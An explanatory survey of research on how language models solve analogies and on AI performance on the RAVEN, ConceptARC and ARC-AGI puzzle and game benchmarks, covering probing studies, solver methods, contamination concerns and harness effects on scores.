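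To rule out other explanations for success and failure, the researchers kept an item only if the model could recall both facts, for example who wrote *Persuasion*. They also dropped items the model could answer without the first pair, since "1984" alone might suggest Orwell. For each model, they then took 500 of the remaining items that it got right and 500 that it got wrong.

Next, they stopped the last token from drawing on particular earlier tokens. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers lowered accuracy noticeably. By the middle layers, the information needed from the first pair seems to be already stored at the position of "Jane Austen".

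To find out what a hidden state contained, Lee and colleagues copied it into another prompt that listed pairs with their relations, such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of", and let the model complete the last entry. For an analogy about people and their books, they counted the relation as present if the model wrote "author of". Facts about the individual people and books were present whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but the relation was present much less often when it had failed.

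They then tried to correct the errors. First they replaced the opening pair with one that had the same relation, taken from an analogy the model had solved. If the answer was still wrong, they copied the hidden state of the pair's second member, such as "Jane Austen", to the position of the word "as", which links the two halves.

| Model | Errors corrected by a new first pair | Remaining errors corrected by copying | All errors corrected |
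|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 38% | 38% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 31% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B | 32% | 26% | 50% |

The first repair suggests that the model had failed to extract the relation from the original pair, and the second that it had extracted the relation but not passed it on. The figures for copying are somewhat inflated because Lee and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and reported the best. This part of the study covered only three relations: a country's official language, a book's author and a musical work's composer.

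To study longer analogies, researchers used StoryAnalogy questions with only two options, an analogous story and a distractor that shares many nouns with the source story. They matched a token in one story with a token in another if the tokens' hidden states were each other's nearest neighbours. The alignment score is the number of matches divided by the number of tokens in the shorter story. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs".

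When a model answered correctly, the source story aligned better with the analogous story, most clearly in the middle layers. When it answered wrongly, the source mostly aligned better with the distractor. The alignment resembles the one-to-one pairing in structure-mapping theory, but its link to correct answers is only a correlation, because Lee and colleagues didn't alter the alignment to see whether the answer changed. They also trained probes to separate analogous pairs of stories from distractor pairs, and these averaged 82.9 per cent accuracy across layers 20 to 30 of the Qwen model. However, a probe could tell the pairs apart by how many words they share, which weakens this evidence.

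### When a probe does better than a prompt

If a model can fail to use a relation that its hidden states contain, testing it with questions may underestimate it. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) compared questioning models with examining their hidden states. One task was to rank short proverb-based stories from Sourati and colleagues by how well they matched a given story. The other was to find phrases with parallel structure in Latin sermons by Augustine, such as (in translation) "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened".

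McGovern and colleagues trained probes on Meta's small Llama 3 models and also prompted the same models for rankings. They could only prompt OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, because the developers don't release the models' internals. They measured performance by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 if every true match ranks above every other candidate.

| Method | Stories | Latin phrases |
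|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, best probe | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 1B, prompted | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.82 | 0.91 |

On the Latin phrases, the probe did about five times as well as the prompted model. McGovern and colleagues take this to mean that the small models encode the parallel structure but can't use it to follow instructions. However, parallel phrases usually stand close together in a sermon, and a method that used only distance scored 0.98. Nearby phrases probably have similar hidden states, so the probe may have detected closeness. The prompted models saw the candidates in random order and couldn't use distance, which may explain most of the gap.

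The stories don't have this problem, and the probe found no hidden ability there. It barely improved on a simple measure of how similar the hidden states were (0.32). GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better, which supports the suspicion that older and smaller models' poor results on story analogies don't carry over to newer ones. But McGovern and colleagues mixed near and far analogies in the candidate lists, so the 0.82 doesn't show how well either model handles the far ones.

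### How training could produce analogies

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) defines an analogical argument as one that concludes that if two things share certain properties, they are also likely to share a further one. The argument has a similarity premise (the two things have something in common), an attribution premise (one of them has another property) and a conclusion (so does the other). In the paper's example, a model learns in training that a pika has feathers, that a finch has feathers and that a pika is a bird. The test is whether it concludes that a finch is a bird. Real pikas are furry relatives of the rabbit, but the theory concerns whether the property transfers, not whether the conclusion is true.

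Xu and colleagues analysed a very simple model, with one attention layer and a second layer that turns its output into an answer. They proved that the model makes no errors on the conclusions if it trains on all three facts together and the similarity facts appear often enough. Training gives "finch" and "pika" almost identical internal representations because both have to lead to "feathers". As a result, when the second layer learns to answer "bird" for the pika, it gives the same answer for the finch.

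The model succeeds if it learns the similarity first and the extra property second. If it learns that the pika is a bird before it learns that the pika has feathers, it can fit all the facts and still fail on the finch. In the analysis, the attention layer trains only in the first phase, so in this order the two animals never get a shared representation. The result is therefore partly a product of the set-up. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed qualitatively with the theory.

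The theory also covers some two-step inferences. Suppose a model learns that Paris is in France and that France is in Europe. If its training data also link France to itself, Paris and France both have a link to France, and this shared property can let "in Europe" pass from France to Paris.

Xu and colleagues consider their definition consistent with Gentner's theory. But feathers are an attribute in her terms, so she would call the finch and the pika literally similar. Like the parallelogram account, Xu and colleagues' theory explains analogy by positions in a space. It doesn't yet explain how a model could match the roles in two stories whose characters have nothing in common. It also concerns facts learned in training, while the three-stage procedure works on examples in the prompt.

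Li and Webb found that varied training data mattered most for that procedure. They changed the label on one token inside a network and counted how often the answer switched to the one the other rule would give. The answer almost never switched in networks trained on 200 examples and always switched in those trained on 100,000. When networks first mastered the task, the answer never switched in those with a vocabulary of 50 tokens and nearly always switched in those with 500 or more. Much longer training eventually produced labels even in the networks with small vocabularies.

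The design of the network mattered much less, and even a network with no attention switched every time. But Li and Webb's networks reproduced only the first of the three stages. They applied the rule by a different method from the heads in Llama, so there is more than one way to solve the task.

### Do the strongest models work the same way?

The largest models in these studies have 70 or 72 billion parameters and date from 2024, and several of the experiments used models less than a tenth of that size. The three-stage procedure probably exists in some form in today's strongest models. Yang and colleagues found it in every model they tested that could do the task, from 2 billion parameters upwards, and Li and Webb's results suggest that more varied training data encourage it.

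These details may not apply to other models. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to make Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples, although Wessel's had worked well in Gemma 2. The weaknesses are even less likely to appear in other models, at least in the same form. Llama 3 could hardly rank the Latin phrases when prompted, but GPT-5.2 ranked them well.

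These experiments mostly examine the prediction of a single token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. If it wrote "the relation is author of" and then applied it, the relation would no longer have to pass through the hidden state of the word "as". The errors that Lee and colleagues repaired might then become rare even if the underlying heads stayed the same. Researchers could test this on a reasoning model with public weights by changing the relation in its written steps and, separately, in its hidden states, then comparing how often each change alters the final answer.

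## What do grid puzzles measure, and how were they solved?

Models can find shortcuts in the design of a test as well as in their training data. One example involves Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test the English psychologist John Raven published in 1938. The solver picks the missing piece of a pattern from a list. Psychologists use the test to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new kinds of problems.

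### Answering without the question

Raven's test has only a few dozen items, far too few to train a neural network, so in 2019 Chi Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that generates simplified ones. Their dataset, RAVEN, has 70,000 puzzles with eight answer options each. The program made each of the seven wrong options by changing one feature of the right answer.

Suppose the right answer is a large grey triangle. The wrong options might be a large grey square, a large grey circle, a small grey triangle, a medium grey triangle, and large triangles in black, white and stripes. Six of the eight options are triangles, six are large and five are grey. Anyone who picks the most common shape, size and shade gets the right answer without looking at the grid.

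In 2021 Sheng Hu and colleagues trained networks on the answer options alone. One network scored about as well as it had when trained on the whole puzzle. When Hu's team rebalanced the options so that the most common features no longer revealed the answer, the score fell to about one in eight, the level of random guessing.

Bongard problems, which the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard devised in the 1960s, have no answer options to exploit. The solver sees six pictures on the left and six on the right and has to state the rule that separates them, such as "large" against "small". *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) notes that several studies have found that models do badly on Bongard problems mainly because of poor vision, and the same seems to hold for RAVEN. A low score on a picture puzzle is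 therefore weak evidence of poor reasoning.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a more general way to think about such tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, published in 2019. He objected to measuring intelligence by skill at particular tasks, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or handwritten rules. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking account of three things:

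- Priors are what the system already knows when it starts to learn a task.
- Experience is the information it gets from examples and practice.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution its experience leaves it to work out.

In simplified form, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The full version also weights the tasks and the level of skill the system reaches. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two systems learn a game to the same standard, its difficulty is 0.6 for both, and both have priors of 0.1. If the first needs experience worth 0.2 and the second needs 0.5, the first scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and the second scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1.

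Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and no general method can find that program. As a practical substitute, Chollet designed a test meant to hold them steady, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which he later renamed ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Its puzzles draw only on "core knowledge" that nearly all people acquire as small children, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, and every solver gets the same few examples of it.

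### A small grid task

An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and then a new input grid. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output and draw the output for the new one. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours. Solvers get two attempts (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). An answer counts only if every cell is right.

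Language models usually receive the grids as numbers, with 0 for black, 2 for red, 3 for green, 4 for yellow and 5 for grey. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, discuss a task with one grey cell in each row of a 3 × 3 grid. Two examples might look like this:

```
0 0 5      3 3 3
0 5 0  →   4 4 4
5 0 0      2 2 2

5 0 0      2 2 2
0 5 0  →   4 4 4
5 0 0      2 2 2
```

In both pairs, a grey cell on the left turns its row red, one in the centre turns it yellow and one on the right turns it green. The first pair also fits a rule that colours the rows green, yellow and red from top to bottom, but the second pair does not, because its top row is red. If the new input has grey cells on the right, left and centre, from top to bottom, its rows become green, red and yellow.

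The examples can fit more than one rule. Another research project extended this task to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions and colouring the row according to which region contains the odd cell. Beger, Yi and Mitchell point out that this rule fits the examples, but that a solver would have little reason to think of it.

People can solve most of these tasks. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent, but a larger study of the somewhat easier public evaluation tasks found an average of 64 per cent. In 2025 Chollet and his colleagues released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but usually combines two or more rules in one task. They also removed tasks that a computer could solve by brute force. Each task they kept had been solved by at least two members of the public, and the average test-taker scored 60 per cent.

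### Searching for a program

The best entries in the first ARC competition, in 2020, mostly searched for programs, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). The designers of such an entry write a list of small operations, such as finding an object, recolouring it or filling a row. The computer chains these operations in different ways, runs each chain on the example inputs and keeps those that reproduce every example output. It then runs one of those chains on the new input.

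This method needs no training data, but the number of possible chains grows quickly with their length. A list of 100 operations gives a million chains of three and ten billion chains of five. The method also fails if the task needs an operation that isn't on the list. Scores improved only gradually for several years.

A recent program called AlexNot applies the approach without any neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, treat a rule as a short description of the examples. AlexNot scores candidate programs on both errors and complexity. In the grey-cell task, a program that stored the two output grids would make no errors on the examples, but it would be long and could not work out the output for a new input. "Colour each row by the position of its grey cell" is accurate and much shorter. AlexNot looks for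 such programs by evolutionary search, which keeps the better candidates and builds new ones from them. Handwritten pattern detectors steer the search towards likely steps.

AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, or 13.33 per cent. Each task took about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger compare AlexNot's score with those of the top three entries in the 2025 competition, the third of which scored 12.64 per cent, although those entries faced different, private tasks. Combining AlexNot with the 2025 winner, a neural network, gave 31.53 per cent on the competition leaderboard. Case and Danger report that this was better than either did alone, so the two must have solved partly different tasks.

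### Training on the puzzle itself

A language model's weights (its adjustable numbers) normally stay fixed after training. In test-time training, the solver adjusts them again for each new puzzle. It first makes extra examples by rotating or mirroring the grids and swapping colours. The two example pairs above become 16 if the solver uses all eight rotations and reflections. It then trains the network briefly on these pairs so that the weights encode that puzzle's rule. Some solvers also use the network to score possible answers in several rotated views, and prefer an answer that gets a high probability in all of them.

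This method produced the winning score in 2024, about 54 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. It won again in 2025, when a team called NVARC scored 24.03 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents a task. NVARC had first trained its model on many artificial puzzles. With this method, a model learns a new skill from a few examples, as Chollet's definition requires, but only after a lot of earlier training.

Very small networks use less of that earlier practice. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, a ten-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 70B. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working numbers, and revises both up to 16 times. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 45 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a similar result from a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card.

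CompressARC's 76,000 parameters start from random values for every puzzle, and it trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. Like AlexNot, it looks for the shortest description of the examples, but by adjusting its parameters instead of writing programs. It solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. By Chollet's definition, that may be more impressive than a higher score from a model trained on much of the internet, because CompressARC had almost no experience.

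### Writing, running and correcting code

In the third method, the refinement loop, a language model proposes a program and software tests it on the examples. In the grey-cell task, the model might first write code that colours the rows green, yellow and red from top to bottom. This code gets the first pair right, but on the second it colours the top row green when it should be red. The software sends this error to the model, which writes a new version, and the cycle repeats until the program reproduces every example.

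Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang each built a solver of this kind in 2025. Berman's kept many candidate rules in plain English and improved the best ones, while Pang's worked in Python and built up a library of useful pieces of code. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that Berman's solver scored 79.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and that Pang's scored 77.1 and 26.0 per cent.

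Having a model revise its answers in a loop can raise its score considerably, but it also costs more. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at 81 cents a task. With a harness (the software around a model) from the company Poetiq, it reached 54 per cent at about $31 a task. Poetiq's system has the model write code, runs and corrects that code, and combines several independent attempts, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

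Reasoning models do something similar in their written steps, proposing a rule, checking it and starting again. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 to solve the same task.

By 2026 competitors were combining most of these methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of an open model write and test programs separately, and another step reviews and revises their answers. Frieder compressed the 176-billion-parameter model to fit on four modest graphics cards and trained it further on records of its own attempts. The system scored 87.22 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in twelve hours, without internet access. Frieder attributes the score to many small choices rather than any single component.

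### From 24 to 91 per cent in a year

Competition entries run offline on limited hardware, and the organisers score them on private tasks. Commercial models run on their developers' computers, so the organisers test them on separate "semi-private" tasks, which carry some risk of leaking. The table combines figures from Chollet and colleagues; Beger, Yi and colleagues; ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the competition; and two more recent sources, ARC Prize's *Results* page and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

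| When | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Competition winner | about 54% | |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3-preview, high effort | 88% | |
| 2025 | Competition winner (NVARC) | | 24.03% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
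| 2026 | Competition winner (Yi-Chia Chen) | | 91.25% |

Four teams passed the 85 per cent threshold for the Grand Prize in the 2026 competition. GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 all scored 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, so they may be failing the same one or two tasks. The strongest models now clearly outscore the average person on both tests.

The competition results are the least likely to come from leaked answers, because the test tasks are private and the entries run offline. But a model can still practise on thousands of similar puzzles beforehand.

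### Had the models seen the puzzles before?

ARC Prize found a sign of such practice in late 2025. Its test prompt contained only grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, the colours ARC uses. The model almost certainly learned this from ARC puzzles in its training data. ARC Prize argued that a model can "overfit" even to private tasks if they closely resemble the public ones, doing well on ARC without becoming equally good at other new problems. ARC Prize could not tell whether developers had trained on the puzzles deliberately, or how much this had helped.

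Beger, Yi and Mitchell cite reports that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 were trained on ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks. Chollet intended those tasks for training, so using them isn't cheating, but it gave the models far more relevant practice than a person has when first seeing the test.

In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and &, which leaves every rule unchanged. They ran GPT-5.2 twice on each version of the public tasks:

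| | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

They attribute the drop to training on ARC tasks in their usual format. That is plausible, but models may simply handle any grid of digits better than a grid of punctuation. When Lewis and Mitchell made a similar swap in the Digit Matrices, GPT-4's score hardly changed. The ARC result therefore shows that GPT-5.2 depended on the format, but the cause is less certain.

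Chollet's definition takes into account a solver's priors and experience as well as its skill, but a score measures only skill. Developers don't publish how many ARC-like puzzles their models have practised on, so GPT-6.2's score of 95.8 per cent shows that it is very good at these puzzles but not how efficiently it learned to solve them. ARC Prize has since moved on to ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver must discover the rules of a game by playing it.

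### The right answer from a different rule

A solver can also produce the right grid using a rule the puzzle's author did not intend. Researchers have studied this with ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles that Arseny Moskvichev, Melanie Mitchell and a colleague built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". One reason for building it, according to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), was that the original ARC might be too hard to be useful for research.

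In their main study, Beger and colleagues asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for both the output grid and the rule in words. They then sorted the rules into those that matched the intended rule, those that fitted the examples in some other way and those that were wrong. One task, with colours written as numbers, asks for the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to list the numbers that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest, or the only number if the list had just one. For the input 2 5 7, both rules give 5. For 5 2 7, the middle colour is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5. Claude's rule happened to give the right answer on the actual test grid.

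When it could also run code, o3 got 75.6 per cent of the 480 grids right, slightly more than people, who got 73 per cent. About 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did 19 per cent of Claude's. For people the figure was about 7 per cent, or 9 per cent if rules that were missing or too vague to classify are excluded. A model's written rule might not describe how it solved the task, but the rules matched the models' own grids in over 90 per cent of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked.

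The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since people saw coloured pictures and had no numbers to sort. Nobody has yet tested people on the numerical version. Still, the models' unintended rules would fail on a new grid whose colours were in a different order, while most of the people's rules would still work.

When the puzzles were shown as pictures instead of numbers, the models' accuracy fell sharply, as it had on Bongard problems. Without code, o3 got only 5.6 per cent of the grids right. With code, it got 29.2 per cent right but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent, so it sometimes understood a puzzle and then failed to draw the answer. Accuracy can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

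### Ten grids for every rule

Testing a model on more grids should expose a rule that only happens to fit. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate new tasks for the 16 concepts. They checked 1,600 of these tasks by hand and gave each one three examples and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open model they tested, solved 63 per cent of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the tasks, but all ten in only 23 per cent.

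Both figures would be the same for a solver that either understood a rule perfectly or missed it completely. Qwen's were far apart. It usually understood part of the rule, or understood all of it but made mistakes applying it. The grids could be at fault in some tasks, but at least one model solved all ten grids in 69 per cent of tasks.

The models also averaged 54 per cent on the original ConceptARC, against 31 per cent on the new tasks. Contamination may account for some of the gap, because the originals have been public since 2023, but the new tasks may also be harder. For instance, the original counting tasks usually ask for a separate bar, while many new ones ask for coloured stripes on top of the input grid.

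Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network, with 18 million parameters, from scratch on the tasks' examples, and it solved 18 per cent of the test grids. When they gave it 24 examples per task instead of three, it solved 77 per cent. Under Chollet's definition, this extra experience counts against the solver.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined whether Qwen internally groups tasks by what they have in common. In its middle layers, two tasks that use the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, were closer together than two with different operations 73 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. For tasks that share a concept, the figure was 64.5 per cent. Qwen therefore seems to represent what a task requires somewhat abstractly, but the researchers did not test whether it uses these groupings to solve the puzzles.

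### Using the rule in other ways

Someone who understands the grey-cell rule can do more with it than complete one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell turned this into a benchmark, PotARCin, which tests each rule in five ways:

- Definition: write a program that applies the rule to any valid grid.
- Classification: say which of five input and output pairs follow the rule.
- Constrained generation: invent a new pair that follows it.
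- Editing: repair a pair that breaks it.
- Inversion: work back from an output to a possible input. For green, red and yellow rows, the grey cells must have been on the right, the left and in the centre.

Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were tested on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. These three solved 84 to 89 per cent of the tasks in the usual way, and the other two solved 63 and 73 per cent. The models passed all five tests on 21 to 58 per cent of the tasks, 25 to 52 percentage points lower than their usual scores.

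Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that passed each test 90 per cent of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. Chance also plays a role, as GPT-5.4 passed 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. Neither point explains why models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program. That looks much more like a gap in understanding, though longer reasoning might narrow it, as most of the models ran at low effort.

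Beger, Yi and Mitchell then wrote 50 new tasks by hand, and the models passed all five tests on only 1 to 8 per cent of them. The team kept only tasks for which at least one colleague who had not written the task found the right grid, so the tasks are solvable, but it didn't measure how many people would pass all five tests. The team judged the new tasks harder than ARC-AGI-1 and easier than ARC-AGI-2, so some of the drop in scores from the public tasks reflects the new tasks' greater difficulty. Practice on the public tasks probably explains part of the rest.

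## Can models find the rules of an unknown game by playing it?

A grid puzzle gives the solver a few finished examples from which to work out the rule. In an unfamiliar video game without instructions, a player has to discover the rules by trying things and also work out what counts as winning. ARC Prize released a test of this kind, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026, when the best models scored below 1 per cent. By November a model had reached 100 per cent, but only with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. The same model scored 70.3 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software. People disagree about which score better reflects the model's ability.

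### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. On each turn the player presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move, and then sees the new grid. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists four abilities these games require: exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting a goal, and planning moves that reach it. The older grid puzzles mainly tested model-building.

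The games assume only the same kind of core knowledge as the earlier puzzles, plus simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and avoided resemblances to existing games. They also checked that their own games differed enough from one another. If one program could solve two games and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too alike. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. After the tutorial, random moves should almost never win a level.

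Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games in which at least two of them finished every level. So when ARC Prize says people can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that some people can solve each one, not that a typical person would finish them all.

ARC Prize has published 25 of the 135 games, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models, and keeps 55 fully private for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

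### Counting moves

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many actions a player needs. For one level it is

level score = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among the testers who completed the level. If the baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 40, it scores (20 ÷ 40)² = 25 per cent. Without the square it would get 50 per cent, which ARC Prize thought too generous for such a wasteful solution. The model gets a little extra credit for beating the baseline, up to a cap.

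ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can reason or run code between moves without adding to its total. It stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, and an unfinished level scores zero.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. Suppose a model finishes three levels and then gets stuck:

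| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 50 | 36% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | not finished | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not finished | 0% |

The score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.36) ÷ 15 = 17.2 per cent. Even a model that was very efficient on those three levels could score no more than 6/15, or 40 per cent. The final result is the average score over all games.

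A score of 100 per cent is hard for people to reach too, because the baseline for each level excludes everyone who failed to finish it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester at 48 per cent on the public games, based on the official game logs.

The measure is closer than the earlier puzzle scores to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, because each action is experience that the player needed. But it doesn't count practice on similar games before the test.

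### Why the first models failed

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4, GPT-5.4 0.2 and Grok 4.20 0.1. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1 per cent. ARC Prize investigated why in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Its staff collected logs of the two models playing the public games, wrote a winning strategy for each game, and had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with those strategies. The analysis covered 160 runs, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

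The blogger ddxgz describes two of the errors that the analysis found. In the first, a model understood a local effect but did not infer the correct general rule from it. For example, a model might notice that clicking a tile turns it blue without working out that the tiles have to match a pattern elsewhere on the grid. In the second, a model treated the game as one it knew from training. This is an analogy with a badly chosen source, like the tunnel story that misled some of Gick and Holyoak's students. ARC Prize's designers had avoided resemblances to existing games, so a rule borrowed from a known game was unlikely to fit.

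### Forgetting after every move

Part of the explanation may lie outside the models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.78 per cent in July 2026, although it had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's staff found that much of the problem came from ARC Prize's harness, the software around the model.

That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 grids, and on a long level the model could no longer see its early experiments.

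OpenAI repeated the test with retained reasoning, which keeps the model's private thinking in the conversation, and compaction, which replaces an overlong history with a summary. It uses both settings in its own products. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

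These results make the earlier failure analysis harder to interpret. A model that forgets its reasoning after every move could easily notice local effects without ever combining them into a rule. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 probably played under similar conditions, so some of their apparent reasoning errors may have been memory errors.

### Two harnesses, two rankings

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features from the model's developer to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and compact long conversations. ARC Prize cannot see this reasoning, and its software only stores it and passes it back.

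The table shows scores on the semi-private games. Most come from ARC Prize. The standard scores for the last three models, published in December, come from Faisal's account. A blank means ARC Prize published no separate score.

| When (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
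| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list of results doesn't show which harness produced Claude Fable 5.2's score of 97.7 per cent, but it must be the adapter if the standard score was 81.2 per cent. The ranking depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads by almost eleven points with the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 leads narrowly with the adapter, where scores are close to the maximum.

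A high score on the older, static puzzles doesn't guarantee a high score on the games. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 when it scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 83.9 and 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4 and 2.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The harness may account for some of that gap, but the games evidently require some ability that can differ greatly between models with similar skill at static grids.

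### How Astra played

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to do about as well as the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its results at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
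| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More reasoning before each move raised the score considerably with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter, so remembering earlier reasoning seems to have helped more than doing a lot of new reasoning. More reasoning also cost less in total, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

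ARC Prize's staff noticed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of symbols, writing its mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state and plan moves. For an imaginary game, such a note might read "click tile → tile and its neighbours flip; win = all dark". The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July, translating games into algebraic notation and writing equations for reflections.

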